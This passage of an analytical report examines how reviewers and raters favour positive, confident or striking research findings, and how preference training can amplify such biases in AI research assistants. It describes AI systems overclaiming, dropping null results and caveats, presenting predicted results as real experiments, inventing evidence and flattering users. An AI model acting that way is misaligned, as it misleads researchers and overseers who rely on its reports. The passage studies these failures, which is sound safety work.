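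Carol Ting raised another objection, quoted in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog. She pointed out that the analysis seems to treat every replication with a p-value above 0.05 as proof that the original was a false positive, an inference the psychology project had warned against. If some of those original effects are real but smaller than reported, the citation gap applies to exaggerated findings as well as false ones.

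Evidence from economics supports the narrower claim that failed checks do little harm to a paper's reputation. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting*, Ankel-Peters and Fiala studied critical comments that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020. Other researchers rarely cited the comments, and the comments had no effect on citations of the original papers, even when they identified serious problems. The critics and the original authors often disagreed about whether the original contribution still stood, so continuing to cite a paper is not always a mistake. But anyone who treats citations as a sign of quality will miss many later corrections.

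Recent projects have found low replication rates beyond the psychology papers from 2008. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, a network of more than 50 laboratories, reported in 2025 that between 15% and 45% of the biomedical experiments it managed to repeat replicated successfully, depending on the measure. In 2026 Tyner and colleagues reported results from SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. They tested 274 claims from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, and about half replicated. These totals help set a prior for a typical published claim, but they do not show whether surprising claims replicated less often than others. The modest correlation from 2015 is still the most direct evidence on that question.

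### How methods can decline without bad intentions

Reviewers who favour positive results can damage research even if no scientist cheats. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, showed how with a simulation of 100 laboratories that compete to publish. Each laboratory has a level of power, *W*, and a level of effort, *e*, which stands for the care it takes to avoid errors. Its false-positive rate is

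$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1 + (1 - W)\,e}$$

so more effort means fewer false positives. The simulation repeats these steps many times:

1. Each laboratory may start a new study. Careful laboratories work more slowly, and the chance of starting one is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*.
2. The laboratory tests a hypothesis that has a 10% chance of being true, and gets a positive or a negative result.
3. It earns a point for a new positive result. It cannot publish a new negative one.
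4. One of the older laboratories closes. The highest-scoring laboratory in a random sample produces a successor, which copies its methods with occasional small changes.

In one set of runs, Smaldino and McElreath fixed power at 80% and let effort change, starting at 75. The table applies their formulas to laboratories at four levels of effort.

| Effort | False-positive rate | True positives per 100 rounds | False positives per 100 rounds | Share of positives that are false |
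|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 5 | 3 | 36% |
| 20 | 16% | 6 | 11 | 64% |
| 5 | 40% | 7 | 31 | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 8 | 60 | 88% |

In the simulation, the least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one, and nearly all of the difference consists of false results. Its methods therefore spread, and effort falls to its minimum. This decline requires only variation in methods, copying of successful laboratories, and a measure of success that does not distinguish true positives from false ones. No laboratory plans anything or knows which of its results are false.

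Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat one another's work. This slowed the decline but did not stop it, even when the original laboratory's penalty for a failed replication was 100 times the reward for a new positive result. Selection favours the top-scoring laboratories, and a careless laboratory can still be one of them if nobody happens to check its work.

The simulation shows that such a decline is possible, but it doesn't show how fast it happens in real science. Its 10% prior is low for many fields, and real laboratories can lose a good reputation or value careful work for its own sake. In 44 reviews of research in psychology and related fields, Smaldino and McElreath found that average power to detect small effects was only 24% and had not improved over about 60 years, despite repeated calls for larger samples. However, Moniz and colleagues found that unwritten null results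 had become less common, which shows that incentives and habits can also improve.

The simulation rewards laboratories for positive results, surprising or not. A preference for surprise would make more of those results false if it led laboratories to test less likely hypotheses. If 2% of the tested hypotheses were true instead of 10%, 75% of the most careful laboratory's positive results would be false, up from 36%.

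### Reviewers also penalise novel work

Grant reviewers do not always reward novelty. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment within a real grant competition at a medical school. They randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 expert evaluators, which produced 2,130 pairs of evaluator and proposal. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its medical subject terms had never appeared together in earlier research. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.

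Because the assignment was random, differences between strict and lenient evaluators cannot easily explain these patterns. It is less clear whether the lower scores for novelty were a mistake, because highly novel proposals may fail more often and the experiment did not track their outcomes.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied research articles published in 2001. They counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to rank among the most cited 1% after 15 years, but they did worse on citation counts covering only the first few years and tended to appear in less prestigious journals. Their citations also varied more, as one would expect of risky work. A judge who relies on journal prestige or early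 citations would undervalue many of these papers.

To measure something closer to surprise, Shi and Evans (2023, *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*) built a statistical model of which topics and which cited journals tend to occur together, and applied it to tens of millions of papers and patents. Work with combinations that were unlikely under the model was more often among the most cited 10%. Such work most commonly came from researchers in one field who brought a solution to readers in a distant one.

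This is a good argument against treating all surprise as a warning sign. But it concerns studies with unexpected ingredients, which need not reach surprising conclusions. A biology paper may use a physicist's method and still confirm what biologists thought. High citation counts do not show that a result is true, and the data omit unusual combinations that never led to a paper. A model trained on citations could therefore learn to recognise influential work without learning to recognise sound work.

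Together, the studies of reviewers suggest that they like clear, positive results, often dislike results that contradict their expectations, and are wary of highly novel projects. The studies do not show that reviewers generally prefer surprising findings. Readers, journalists or researchers deciding what to pursue may have a stronger preference for such findings, but the evidence on citations only hints at this.

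### From journal reviewers to paid raters

Some of these findings probably apply to anyone who judges research. Reviewers in two experiments noticed fewer errors when they liked the result, and the result influenced their ratings of identical methods. Mahoney found a correlation of 0.94 between reviewers' scores for methods and their overall recommendations. A paid rater who had already seen a result they liked might not judge the methods independently, even if asked to score them separately. Raters also seem just as likely to believe, mistakenly, that null results are less precise, since even trained economists believed this when shown the standard error or p-value.

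Raters, like journals, could also influence which results get reported in the first place. Researchers in the survey programme dropped null results because they expected journals to reject them. If reports that omit null results win more comparisons, training can make an AI research assistant more likely to omit such results, even if it forms no expectation about how raters will respond. Raters will then have fewer null results to judge.

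Other findings may not apply to paid raters. Mahoney's reviewers belonged to a school of thought and were judging a challenge to it. A paid rater reading about puzzles and rewards for the first time has no theory to defend, so a result that offended a behaviourist might seem fresh to them, and surprise could raise their rating instead of lowering it. An outsider's surprise is also weaker evidence than a specialist's that a finding is wrong. Raters who don't know the field might also not penalise novelty, since only someone who knows earlier work can see that a project departs from it.

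A reviewer can reject a weak paper, but a rater who compares two weak reports may have to prefer one of them. Mahoney's reviewers predicted an agreement of 0.72 on their recommendations, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but the actual figure was 0.30. Such disagreement can decide whether a journal publishes a paper, but in preference training it would matter less than the preferences that raters share.

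An experiment on raters would therefore need to vary how surprising a result is separately from whether it is positive, as Chopra and colleagues did with their expert forecasts. Otherwise, a rater who prefers a definite answer over "we found no effect" would look like one who prefers to be surprised.

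## What people and AI judges reward when they rate research output

Journal reviewers are only a stand-in for the raters in preference training. Fewer studies look directly at how people and AI models rate AI-generated research. Most of these use research proposals instead of finished reports, because proposals are quick to generate and compare. Raters then have to guess how the proposed work would turn out, and one team has compared such guesses with the actual results.

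### Ideas rated before and after testing

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 natural language processing researchers to write one research idea each. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. Then 79 researchers, including some of the writers, rated the ideas on scales from 1 to 10 without knowing the source. They judged the AI ideas more novel, with averages of 5.6 to 5.8 compared with 4.8 for the human ideas.

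Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out some of these ideas. Each researcher chose a topic and was randomly assigned an idea; 24 of the ideas came from AI and 19 from humans. The researchers had three months, spent an average of 103 hours, and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, rated the papers on scales close to the original ones.

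The table shows the average scores before and after testing. The correlation column shows how well an idea's early score predicted its later one.

| Score | Source of idea | Before | After | Change | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | AI | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | −0.02 |
| Novelty | Human | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | AI | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | −0.32 |
| Excitement | Human | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 0.21 |
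| Effectiveness | AI | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 0.17 |
| Effectiveness | Human | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| Overall | AI | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | −0.09 |
| Overall | Human | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 0.16 |

The AI ideas had a clear lead over the human ideas before testing, but their scores then fell significantly further on all four scales. Afterwards they scored lower on every scale, although these final differences were not significant when each idea counted once. The experiment therefore shows that the early ratings were too favorable to the AI ideas, but does not establish that the AI ideas were worse.

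Luck, through the winner's curse, explains a small part of the fall. The AI ideas that people carried out had an early excitement score of 5.65, while the two full sets of AI ideas in the earlier study averaged 5.18 and 5.45, so luck would account for no more than about half a point of the 1.76-point fall.

Early scores barely predicted later ones. For AI ideas, early and later excitement scores were even negatively correlated, so the proposals that most excited early reviewers tended to become less exciting papers. But with only 24 ideas, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.09, so the true correlation could be zero. Disagreement among reviewers also weakens any such correlation. The safest reading is that excitement about a proposal poorly predicted excitement about the resulting paper.

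The reviewers' comments help explain why. Many early reviewers assumed the method would work and rated the paper they expected it to produce. One AI idea proposed having native speakers and cultural experts judge a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained that nobody had checked the outputs by hand. Si and colleagues found six AI ideas that had lost a planned human evaluation in this way, but excluding them did not shrink the gap. Another AI proposal relied on data that did not exist. More often, the later reviewers saw weak results, missing comparisons or heavy computing requirements that the early reviewers had not considered.

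Developers who trained a model on the early ratings would be rewarding it for ambitious promises. This matters for projects like that of Gu and her co-authors, who counted excitement towards the score for their model's research ideas. A finished report gives raters more evidence because it contains results, but a rater who cannot rerun the analysis still has to trust much of it.

The evidence is limited to ideas about prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. Newer models may propose more realistic experiments. Of the 66 researchers who started, 23 did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons.

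### What goes into an overall score

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* also reports how closely each quality was correlated with the overall score across individual reviews. The correlation was 0.85 for excitement, 0.73 for novelty, 0.64 for expected effectiveness and only 0.10 for feasibility. Feasibility scores varied about as much as the others, so a lack of variation does not explain their low correlation.

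These correlations do not prove that excitement caused the high scores. Each reviewer scored an idea on every measure, so liking the idea may have raised all the scores, as with Mahoney's reviewers. The rating form also creates some of the correlation. On the form for finished papers, which closely followed the earlier form, an overall score of 5 could mean that an idea was "not exciting enough", and an excitement score of 6 meant that it was exciting enough for a major AI conference.

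Reviewers were not clearly mistaken to give feasibility so little weight. Si's team had asked for ideas that someone could carry out within three months, so reviewers had some reason to take feasibility for granted, although this assumption was wrong for the AI ideas that called for expensive human evaluations.

Reviewers gave weight to evidence once they could see it. For the finished papers, the overall score correlated with soundness at 0.64. Soundness rates whether the methods and experiments were technically correct, and it is the closest either study comes to measuring support. Excitement still had the strongest correlation with the overall score, at 0.77, compared with 0.65 for effectiveness and 0.62 for novelty. A rater can therefore care about both excitement and soundness, and the danger for preference training is greatest when soundness is hard to see.

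### Comparing proposals in pairs

In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected more than 6,000 comparisons of AI-written research proposals from 105 computer scientists. Preference training uses judgments in this same form. For each task, all the AI systems received the titles and abstracts of the same earlier papers and wrote a proposal without searching for more. A researcher then saw two proposals with the systems' names hidden and judged which was better on novelty, feasibility, significance and specificity. For overall quality, the researcher chose the idea they would rather spend time and resources developing.

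When two researchers judged the same pair, they agreed 56.8% of the time on overall quality, 54.4% on novelty and 53.8% on feasibility, rates that look barely better than chance. Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.6 on every question. On this measure, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.6 would normally indicate much closer agreement than these percentages do. The two results are hard to reconcile, so the raters' true level of agreement is unclear.

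In an earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si's team found similar disagreement. They used half of each idea's reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, then checked whether the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 71.9% for a set of real conference submissions. Reviewers may find finished papers easier to judge than proposals, which would make ratings of reports more reliable for training.

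The arena does not show which quality drives the overall preference, because systems that did well on one quality also did well on the rest. Chen's team calculated an overall rating for each of 24 systems, and separate ratings for novelty, feasibility and the other qualities. The overall rating was most closely correlated with specificity, the amount of concrete technical detail, but all of the ratings had correlations above 0.95 with one another.

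This is also why the arena's results do not contradict the tiny correlation between feasibility and overall score in the earlier study. The earlier study calculated its correlation across individual reviews, while the arena's correlations were across whole systems, after averaging hundreds of votes. To learn what the researchers valued most, one would have to take the pairs where one proposal won on novelty and the other on feasibility, and count how often each kind won overall.

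Detail seems to have helped. The weakest systems wrote short proposals in general terms, while the strongest included formulas, algorithms and experimental plans. Between systems of similar strength, researchers preferred the longer proposal 55.8% of the time. Some of this detail is useful, since a precise plan is easier to check and carry out. But a model can add equations to a bad idea as easily as to a good one, and nobody tested whether the detailed proposals worked.

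### Confident wording

A rater may also mistake a confident tone for good evidence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had language models write more and less assertive answers, then asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. Judged against the researchers' own checks, the crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. The models are long out of date, but it was people who missed the errors, and there is little reason to think that readers have changed.

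*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people also prefer more confident answers. It used existing datasets in which people had chosen between two chatbot answers. An AI annotator judged which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, and the researchers then checked how often people had chosen that answer. They tested 40 traits, including confidence, politeness and humour.

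One dataset held 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The annotator saw a difference in confidence in 43% of the pairs, and people chose the more confident answer in about 61% of those, according to Findeis and colleagues' figures. In 27% of the pairs, one answer was more explicit about its limitations or uncertainty, and people chose that answer about 41% of the time.

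People preferred confident answers in all three datasets the team examined, but they did not consistently dislike admitted uncertainty. In MultiPref, where experts and non-experts rated the same answers, people very slightly favoured the answer that admitted more uncertainty. In PRISM, which focuses on controversial topics, they were close to neutral. A developer could therefore get a different result by choosing different raters or questions.

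People may also have had good reasons for choosing confident answers. In the Chatbot Arena data, they chose the answer the annotator judged more factually correct about 67% of the time, and the annotator tended to judge the same answers both more correct and more confident. People may have chosen confident answers because they were right, or because they were longer and better organised, which people also liked. Findeis's team measured correlations and did not try, as Hosking's team had, to change one trait while keeping the others fixed.

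Confidence is also hard to measure. When two members of Findeis's team labelled a sample by hand, they agreed on which answer was more confident only 67% of the time. The choice of AI annotator can reverse a result. In a separate comparison of chatbots, one annotator rated GPT-5.1-Chat's answers as less confident than those of an older model, GPT-4o, and another rated them as much more confident. The preference for confidence is plausible and fits the earlier experiment, but the 61% is only a rough estimate.

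None of these datasets focuses on research reports. Readers of a data analysis need a discussion of uncertainty, which would be of little use to someone asking a chatbot for a recipe. Raters with scientific training might treat a clear statement of limitations as a strength. Until someone repeats the test on reports, the chatbot data show a risk that developers should check for.

### AI judges

Developers often use AI models as raters because they are cheaper and faster than experts. But the models' ratings match expert opinion only partly, and they also reflect preferences that experts don't share.

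Si's team used an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to choose which AI ideas to include in their 2024 study. On pairs of real conference submissions, the judge could tell the accepted paper from the rejected one 71.4% of the time. But when Si also picked 49 ideas by hand from the same pool, only 17 were among the judge's choices. Human reviewers gave Si's selection an average overall score of 5.34 and the judge's selection 4.85.

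Chen's team tested 14 newer models on its 6,000 comparisons. The models agreed with the researchers on which proposal was better between 60% and 73% of the time. They did worst on feasibility, where only three of the 14 exceeded 60%. This weakness matters because a judge should catch proposals that sound impressive but cannot work.

Still, these scores may understate the AI judges' ability. If two researchers really agreed only 57% of the time, even a judge that always knew the majority view would match a single researcher's vote at most about 68% of the time. The best model scored 73%, so the researchers probably agreed more than 57% of the time. Either way, much of the gap between AI judges and experts could come from disagreement among the experts.

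AI judges can also exaggerate preferences that people already have. In the MultiPref data, experts, non-experts and the language model GPT-4-Turbo all tended to choose longer answers with more formatting. This preference was weakest among experts and strongest in GPT-4-Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the AI judge may follow simpler rules than people do. If so, replacing experts with AI raters would make the ratings used in training more consistent but easier to raise with superficial changes.

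Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, tested AI reviewers on whole papers. They took 100 papers that people had submitted to a leading AI conference and had an AI system write 100 papers on the same topics. To save time, the system predicted experimental results instead of running the experiments, and wrote up the predictions as if they were real results. A reviewing system based on the language model DeepSeek-R1 then scored all 200 papers.

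The AI reviewer gave the AI-written papers an average of 6.2 out of 10 and the human papers 5.9. In direct comparisons on the same topic, the AI-written paper scored higher 66% of the time and the human paper 26%, with the rest tied. The reviewer would have accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human ones. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with three other models as reviewers.

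The AI reviewer saw only the papers and had no way to tell that nobody had run the experiments, so its scores don't mean that it preferred made-up results. But a good score is little assurance that the evidence exists. On real papers, the same reviewer had looked fairly reliable. It predicted the conference's decisions with 74% accuracy, and its scores had a correlation of 0.50 with those of human reviewers. A developer who had tested it only on real papers could easily have trusted it to train a research assistant.

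Human annotators did not share the AI reviewer's strong preference for the AI-written papers. Li's team asked them to choose the better paper in each of the 15 pairs where the AI reviewer had most strongly favoured the AI-written one. The annotators chose the human-written paper 57% of the time and the AI-written one 33%. The sample is small, and randomly chosen pairs would have been more informative.

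Wording explains part of the difference. When Li's team had a model rephrase the human-written papers while keeping their content, scores rose as the model rephrased more of the text. Rephrasing 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94, a gain nearly as large as the gap between the human-written and AI-written papers.

The AI reviewer also seemed to give lower scores to criticism. Human papers whose abstracts used more words related to problems such as bias, risk and limitations tended to score lower. AI-written papers with more of these words scored higher, but their abstracts kept a positive tone. Li and colleagues conclude that negative framing lowers the reviewer's scores more than the subjects themselves do. This conclusion rests on correlations, and the papers differed in many other ways. A direct test would have the reviewer score the same finding presented once as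 a failure and once as an opportunity.

If the effect is real, it could work for or against surprising findings. A report that a simple trick doubles a model's accuracy is surprising and good news, so an AI reviewer with this bias would rate it higher. A report that a popular method does not work is just as surprising, but the reviewer might mark it down. The bias would favour optimistic reports, surprising or not, and add to the pressure against null results.

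Leniency has a similar effect. Li's team let the system revise rejected papers using the AI reviewer's comments and resubmit them. After two rounds of revision, every AI-written paper had passed, although the system had still not run any experiments. Human annotators judged that the first revision did make progress on 81 of the 174 problems that rewriting could address. But another 56 problems needed more than rewriting, and a paper could pass without solving them. A model that trains against such a reviewer gets far more than two attempts to pass.

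In some tests, AI reviewers gave higher ratings to text with added qualifications, so they do not always reward boldness. A model trained on such ratings could learn to add cautious phrases without supporting its claims any better.

### How much of this concerns surprise?

None of these studies had raters estimate how likely a claim was before seeing the evidence, so none measured surprise directly. The closest substitutes are novelty, excitement and confidence, and rewarding each one can lead to a different kind of report.

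The novelty ratings mostly measure difference from earlier work. On the form that Si and colleagues used for finished papers, the phrase "unexpected perspective" appears only in the description of the highest score. Among the 40 traits that Findeis's team tested, the closest to surprise is being "more creative and original". In the Chatbot Arena data, people chose the more creative answer about 65% of the time when the answers differed in creativity, but originality is expected in a poem or a joke.

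Excitement is closer to interest, since raters use the form to judge whether the work would be influential. In the only direct comparison, from *AutoDiscovery*, ratings of interest barely changed with how surprising a finding was, which is evidence against a strong preference for surprising findings.

A rater preference for confidence could do particular damage to the reporting of surprising findings. An improbable claim needs more evidence, so an honest report of it will usually contain more caveats. If raters mark down caveats, an honest report of a surprising finding will lose more than an honest report of an ordinary one. A model can avoid that loss by dropping either the surprising claims or the caveats, so raters could teach it to overclaim about surprising findings even if they had no taste for surprise. If they also find surprising claims exciting, the model does better to keep the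 claims and drop the caveats.

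## How training amplifies a small rater preference

Training can turn raters' slight preference for striking reports into a strong tendency in the model. If 60% of raters choose the striking report, a model that maximises its score will write striking reports more than 60% of the time, and with enough training it may write little else.

### From a slight preference to a habit

Suppose a reward model scores a draft *y* as

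$$r(y) = s(y) + b \cdot z(y)$$

where *s* is how well supported the draft looks, *z* is 1 for a striking draft and 0 for a modest one, and *b* is the bonus for surprise. An assistant can hide weak support by leaving out the analyses that disagreed, so suppose both drafts look equally well supported, although only the modest one is. If raters choose the striking draft 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives *b* = ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405.

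Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Most papers write β for the price of drifting, which appeared as τ in the earlier formula. The best possible policy is then

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. For any policy *q*, the training objective equals β log *Z* minus β times the divergence of *q* from π\*. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals π\*, so every other policy does worse. The formula is much older than language models. As *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) explains, physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived versions of it in the 2000s.

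With only two kinds of draft, the formula becomes a rule about odds:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{b/\beta} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model writes the striking draft 10% of the time, odds of 1 to 9. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds by 1.5², or 2.25, and the share rises to 20%. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the share rises to about 86%. The table gives the final share for other preferences.

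| Raters who choose the striking draft | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 11% | 12% | 20% |
| 55% | 12% | 14% | 45% |
| 60% | 14% | 20% | 86% |
| 70% | 21% | 38% | over 99% |

If raters prefer the more striking draft 52% of the time, a developer could not tell that preference from chance in a few hundred comparisons. Yet training on it with a weak penalty doubles the share of striking drafts.

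The 60% preference for the striking draft could come from every rater leaning slightly towards it, or from a fifth of raters always choosing it while the rest choose at random. The reward model learns the same bonus either way. Hiring more raters would measure the preference more precisely without removing it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this point about raters who work under stress. The paper presents a hypothesis without an experiment, but the statistics hold for any persistent preference, even when raters judge independently.

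Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the system write several drafts and keeping the one with the highest score. If the drafts' scores differ only by the surprise bonus, a striking draft is kept whenever there is one, even though four in ten raters would have chosen the modest draft. The share of striking answers rises from 10% with one draft to 34% with four and 81% with sixteen.

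### How real training differs

Real drafts also differ in clarity, length and visible support, and these differences can outweigh a bonus of 0.405. Training rarely reaches the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, as an approximate way to pursue it. Developers also limit how far each step can change the policy, so a run that ends early could leave the share of striking drafts well below 86%.

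The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. Two reward models that rank every pair of drafts identically can therefore produce different policies. The example uses the Bradley-Terry scale, so a developer who rescales the scores before training would get different figures for the same β.

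The effect also depends on how often the starting model writes striking, unsupported drafts. If it writes them once in a thousand times, the same training with β at 0.1 raises their share only to about 5%, and if it never writes them, there is nothing to reinforce. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove a general version of this for flattery in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). The change in a behaviour depends on how strongly it is associated with high reward among the starting model's own outputs, and it shrinks towards zero when the model almost always or almost never shows the behaviour.

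Training can amplify the preference more than the table shows, because developers may train in rounds and use the latest model as the new starting point for the penalty. Each round then multiplies the odds of the striking draft again. With β at 0.5, its share would rise from 10% to 20%, then 36%, then 56%.

### When overclaiming pays

So far the raters have never noticed the missing support. Now suppose they catch an overclaim with probability *d*, and that the draft then loses *c* points. Its average advantage over the modest draft is *b* − *dc*, so training favours overclaiming when

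$$b > d \times c$$

With a bonus of 0.405 and a penalty of 2, overclaiming raises the expected reward if raters catch it less than about 20% of the time. This penalty is fairly harsh, since raters who spotted the problem would choose the striking draft only 17% of the time. The threshold rises to about 23% if the reward model cannot detect the flaw and learns only from the raters' overall split.

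Reviewers sometimes miss even visible errors. Only a quarter of Mahoney's reviewers pointed out the impossible group sizes when the findings supported their views. Assertive wording, which made crowdworkers miss more errors in Hosking's experiment, would lower the rate further. Raters are even less likely to notice when the assistant leaves out an analysis. If they caught only 2% of such omissions, the penalty would have to exceed 20 points. A reward model could not learn a gap that large from raters' choices, because raters would have to choose the offending draft less than once in a hundred million comparisons.

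Training can increase overclaiming even when the average detection rate is high, if some overclaims are harder to catch than others. Suppose nine in ten overclaims are blatant and raters catch half of them, while the rest are subtle and raters catch 5%. Raters then catch about 45% overall, far above the threshold. With β at 1, training reduces overclaiming from 10% of drafts to 7%. With β at 0.1, the blatant overclaims almost disappear, but the subtle ones grow from 1% of drafts to 19%. Shapira and colleagues describe the same reversal in general terms: the average reward for a behaviour determines the outcome under mild training, but a few very high-scoring examples can determine it under strong training.

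A developer who spot-checked the final model in this example would find few of the mistakes that raters had learned to notice, and might conclude that training had made the model more honest.

### Reward models and unintended preferences

No known study has measured the surprise bonus in a reward model, but several have measured bonuses for other features that developers did not mean to reward. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced a bias toward formatting. They removed answers containing bulleted lists or bold text from a set of comparisons, then added a few pairs that differed only in this formatting, with the formatted answer always marked as the winner, and trained a reward model on the mixture.

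The test used 200 pairs of answers for each kind of formatting, and the answers in each pair were identical except that only one had the formatting. Without the added data, the reward model scored the answer with a list higher 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when the added data made up 0.14% of the training data, or about 100 comparisons, and to 77.5% when it made up 0.7%, or at most about 500 comparisons. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

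These percentages measure how often the formatted answer scored higher, not by how much. A reward model that had learned a 60% preference perfectly would score the favoured version higher every time if nothing else differed. The jump from 51% to 77.5% therefore shows that the reward model learned the bias, but not how large the bonus was. The bias was also unusually easy to learn from the added pairs, because the formatted answer always won and nothing else distinguished it. A slight preference for surprise, scattered among reports that differ in many ways, would be harder to learn.

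Zhang and colleagues then trained language models with the biased reward models, and the trained models used more lists and bold text. Methods that kept collecting and scoring fresh outputs during training amplified these habits more than a single pass over a fixed set of comparisons. One such method became about as biased after 20,000 comparisons as the single pass did after 60,000. Zhang's team explain that a model can add formatting much more easily than it can improve its content. The same is probably true of research reports, since an assistant can word a claim boldly without discovering anything.

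Their direct preference optimisation runs used a β of 0.1. That method applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the policy itself, so its β is on the same scale as the example's, and the table's last column is within the range researchers use. However, the runs trained on pairs that a reward model had ranked, so the 86% is not a prediction of their results.

Ordinary data can also produce such preferences without anyone adding them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train popular reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to add jargon, changing as little else as possible, and asked people and four reward models to choose between the versions. The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on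 more than half of these pairs, mostly because the models preferred the version with added jargon.

Across five features, including jargon, length and vagueness, the average correlation between the feature and the choice of answer was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The reward models therefore tended to favor features that people mildly disliked when the answers were otherwise the same. This may be because jargon often appears in answers that are better for other reasons, so the reward models learned to score the jargon itself more highly. Training could produce the same preference for striking claims if they often appear in well-written reports. The comparison does not prove where the preference came from, because the researchers did not retrain the reward models on data without the imbalance.

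### Searching for unknown biases

Both studies tested features that the researchers had already thought of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, built a search for unknown ones, which works in four steps:

1. A language model reads sample answers with their reward scores and suggests features that might explain the high scores.
2. Another model rewrites answers so that each pair differs, as far as possible, only in one suggested feature.
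3. The program measures how much the feature raises the reward, and how often an AI judge prefers the answer that has it. A feature that the reward model likes and the judge dislikes counts as a possible bias.
4. The program keeps the most promising features, asks a language model for variations, and repeats the test.

The search found 17 candidate biases in a reward model that led a standard benchmark at the time, and 10 of them passed a strict statistical test on new data. On questions about politics, for example, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words.

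A more worrying bias appeared in answers to questions about plausible events that never happened. The search found that the reward model gave higher rewards to answers with an unsourced quotation from an official. Wang's team then wrote and tested a broader description, and found that adding specific invented details raised the reward by an average of 2.52 points, about six times the surprise bonus in the example. The AI judge preferred the answers with invented details only 16% of the time. Training a model on this reward would encourage it to invent evidence.

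Wang and colleagues caution that a language model may never learn some of these biases, because its ordinary outputs are so unlike the favoured ones. The odds rule gives the same result, since hardly any model puts three spaces between words and even a large multiple of the starting odds stays tiny. Invented details are a greater risk because language models already produce them. The search could also test for a surprise bonus directly by having the rewriting model make a finding sound more or less expected without changing the evidence.

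OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an unintended preference through the training of the company's commercial models. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that one cause was the reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward scored answers mentioning goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problems. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin".

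The habit also spread beyond the personality. Training rewarded mentions of the creatures only when the model had the personality's instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. OpenAI then found many such mentions in the data used to train a later model, which had an even stronger habit. If training rewards surprise in brainstorming or fiction, a model might likewise come to favour surprising findings in research reports, even if the raters of those reports do not. But overusing a favourite word is a far simpler habit than overclaiming, so the case shows only that such spread can happen.

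The most direct test of the amplification model again concerns flattery. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then used a reward model to select the highest-scoring of several ordinary replies. As the number of replies grew, flattery increased on questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and decreased where corrections had scored higher, as the amplification model predicts. The same comparison for surprising and modest findings would be a good first test of the suspected bias.

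### Learning to mislead raters

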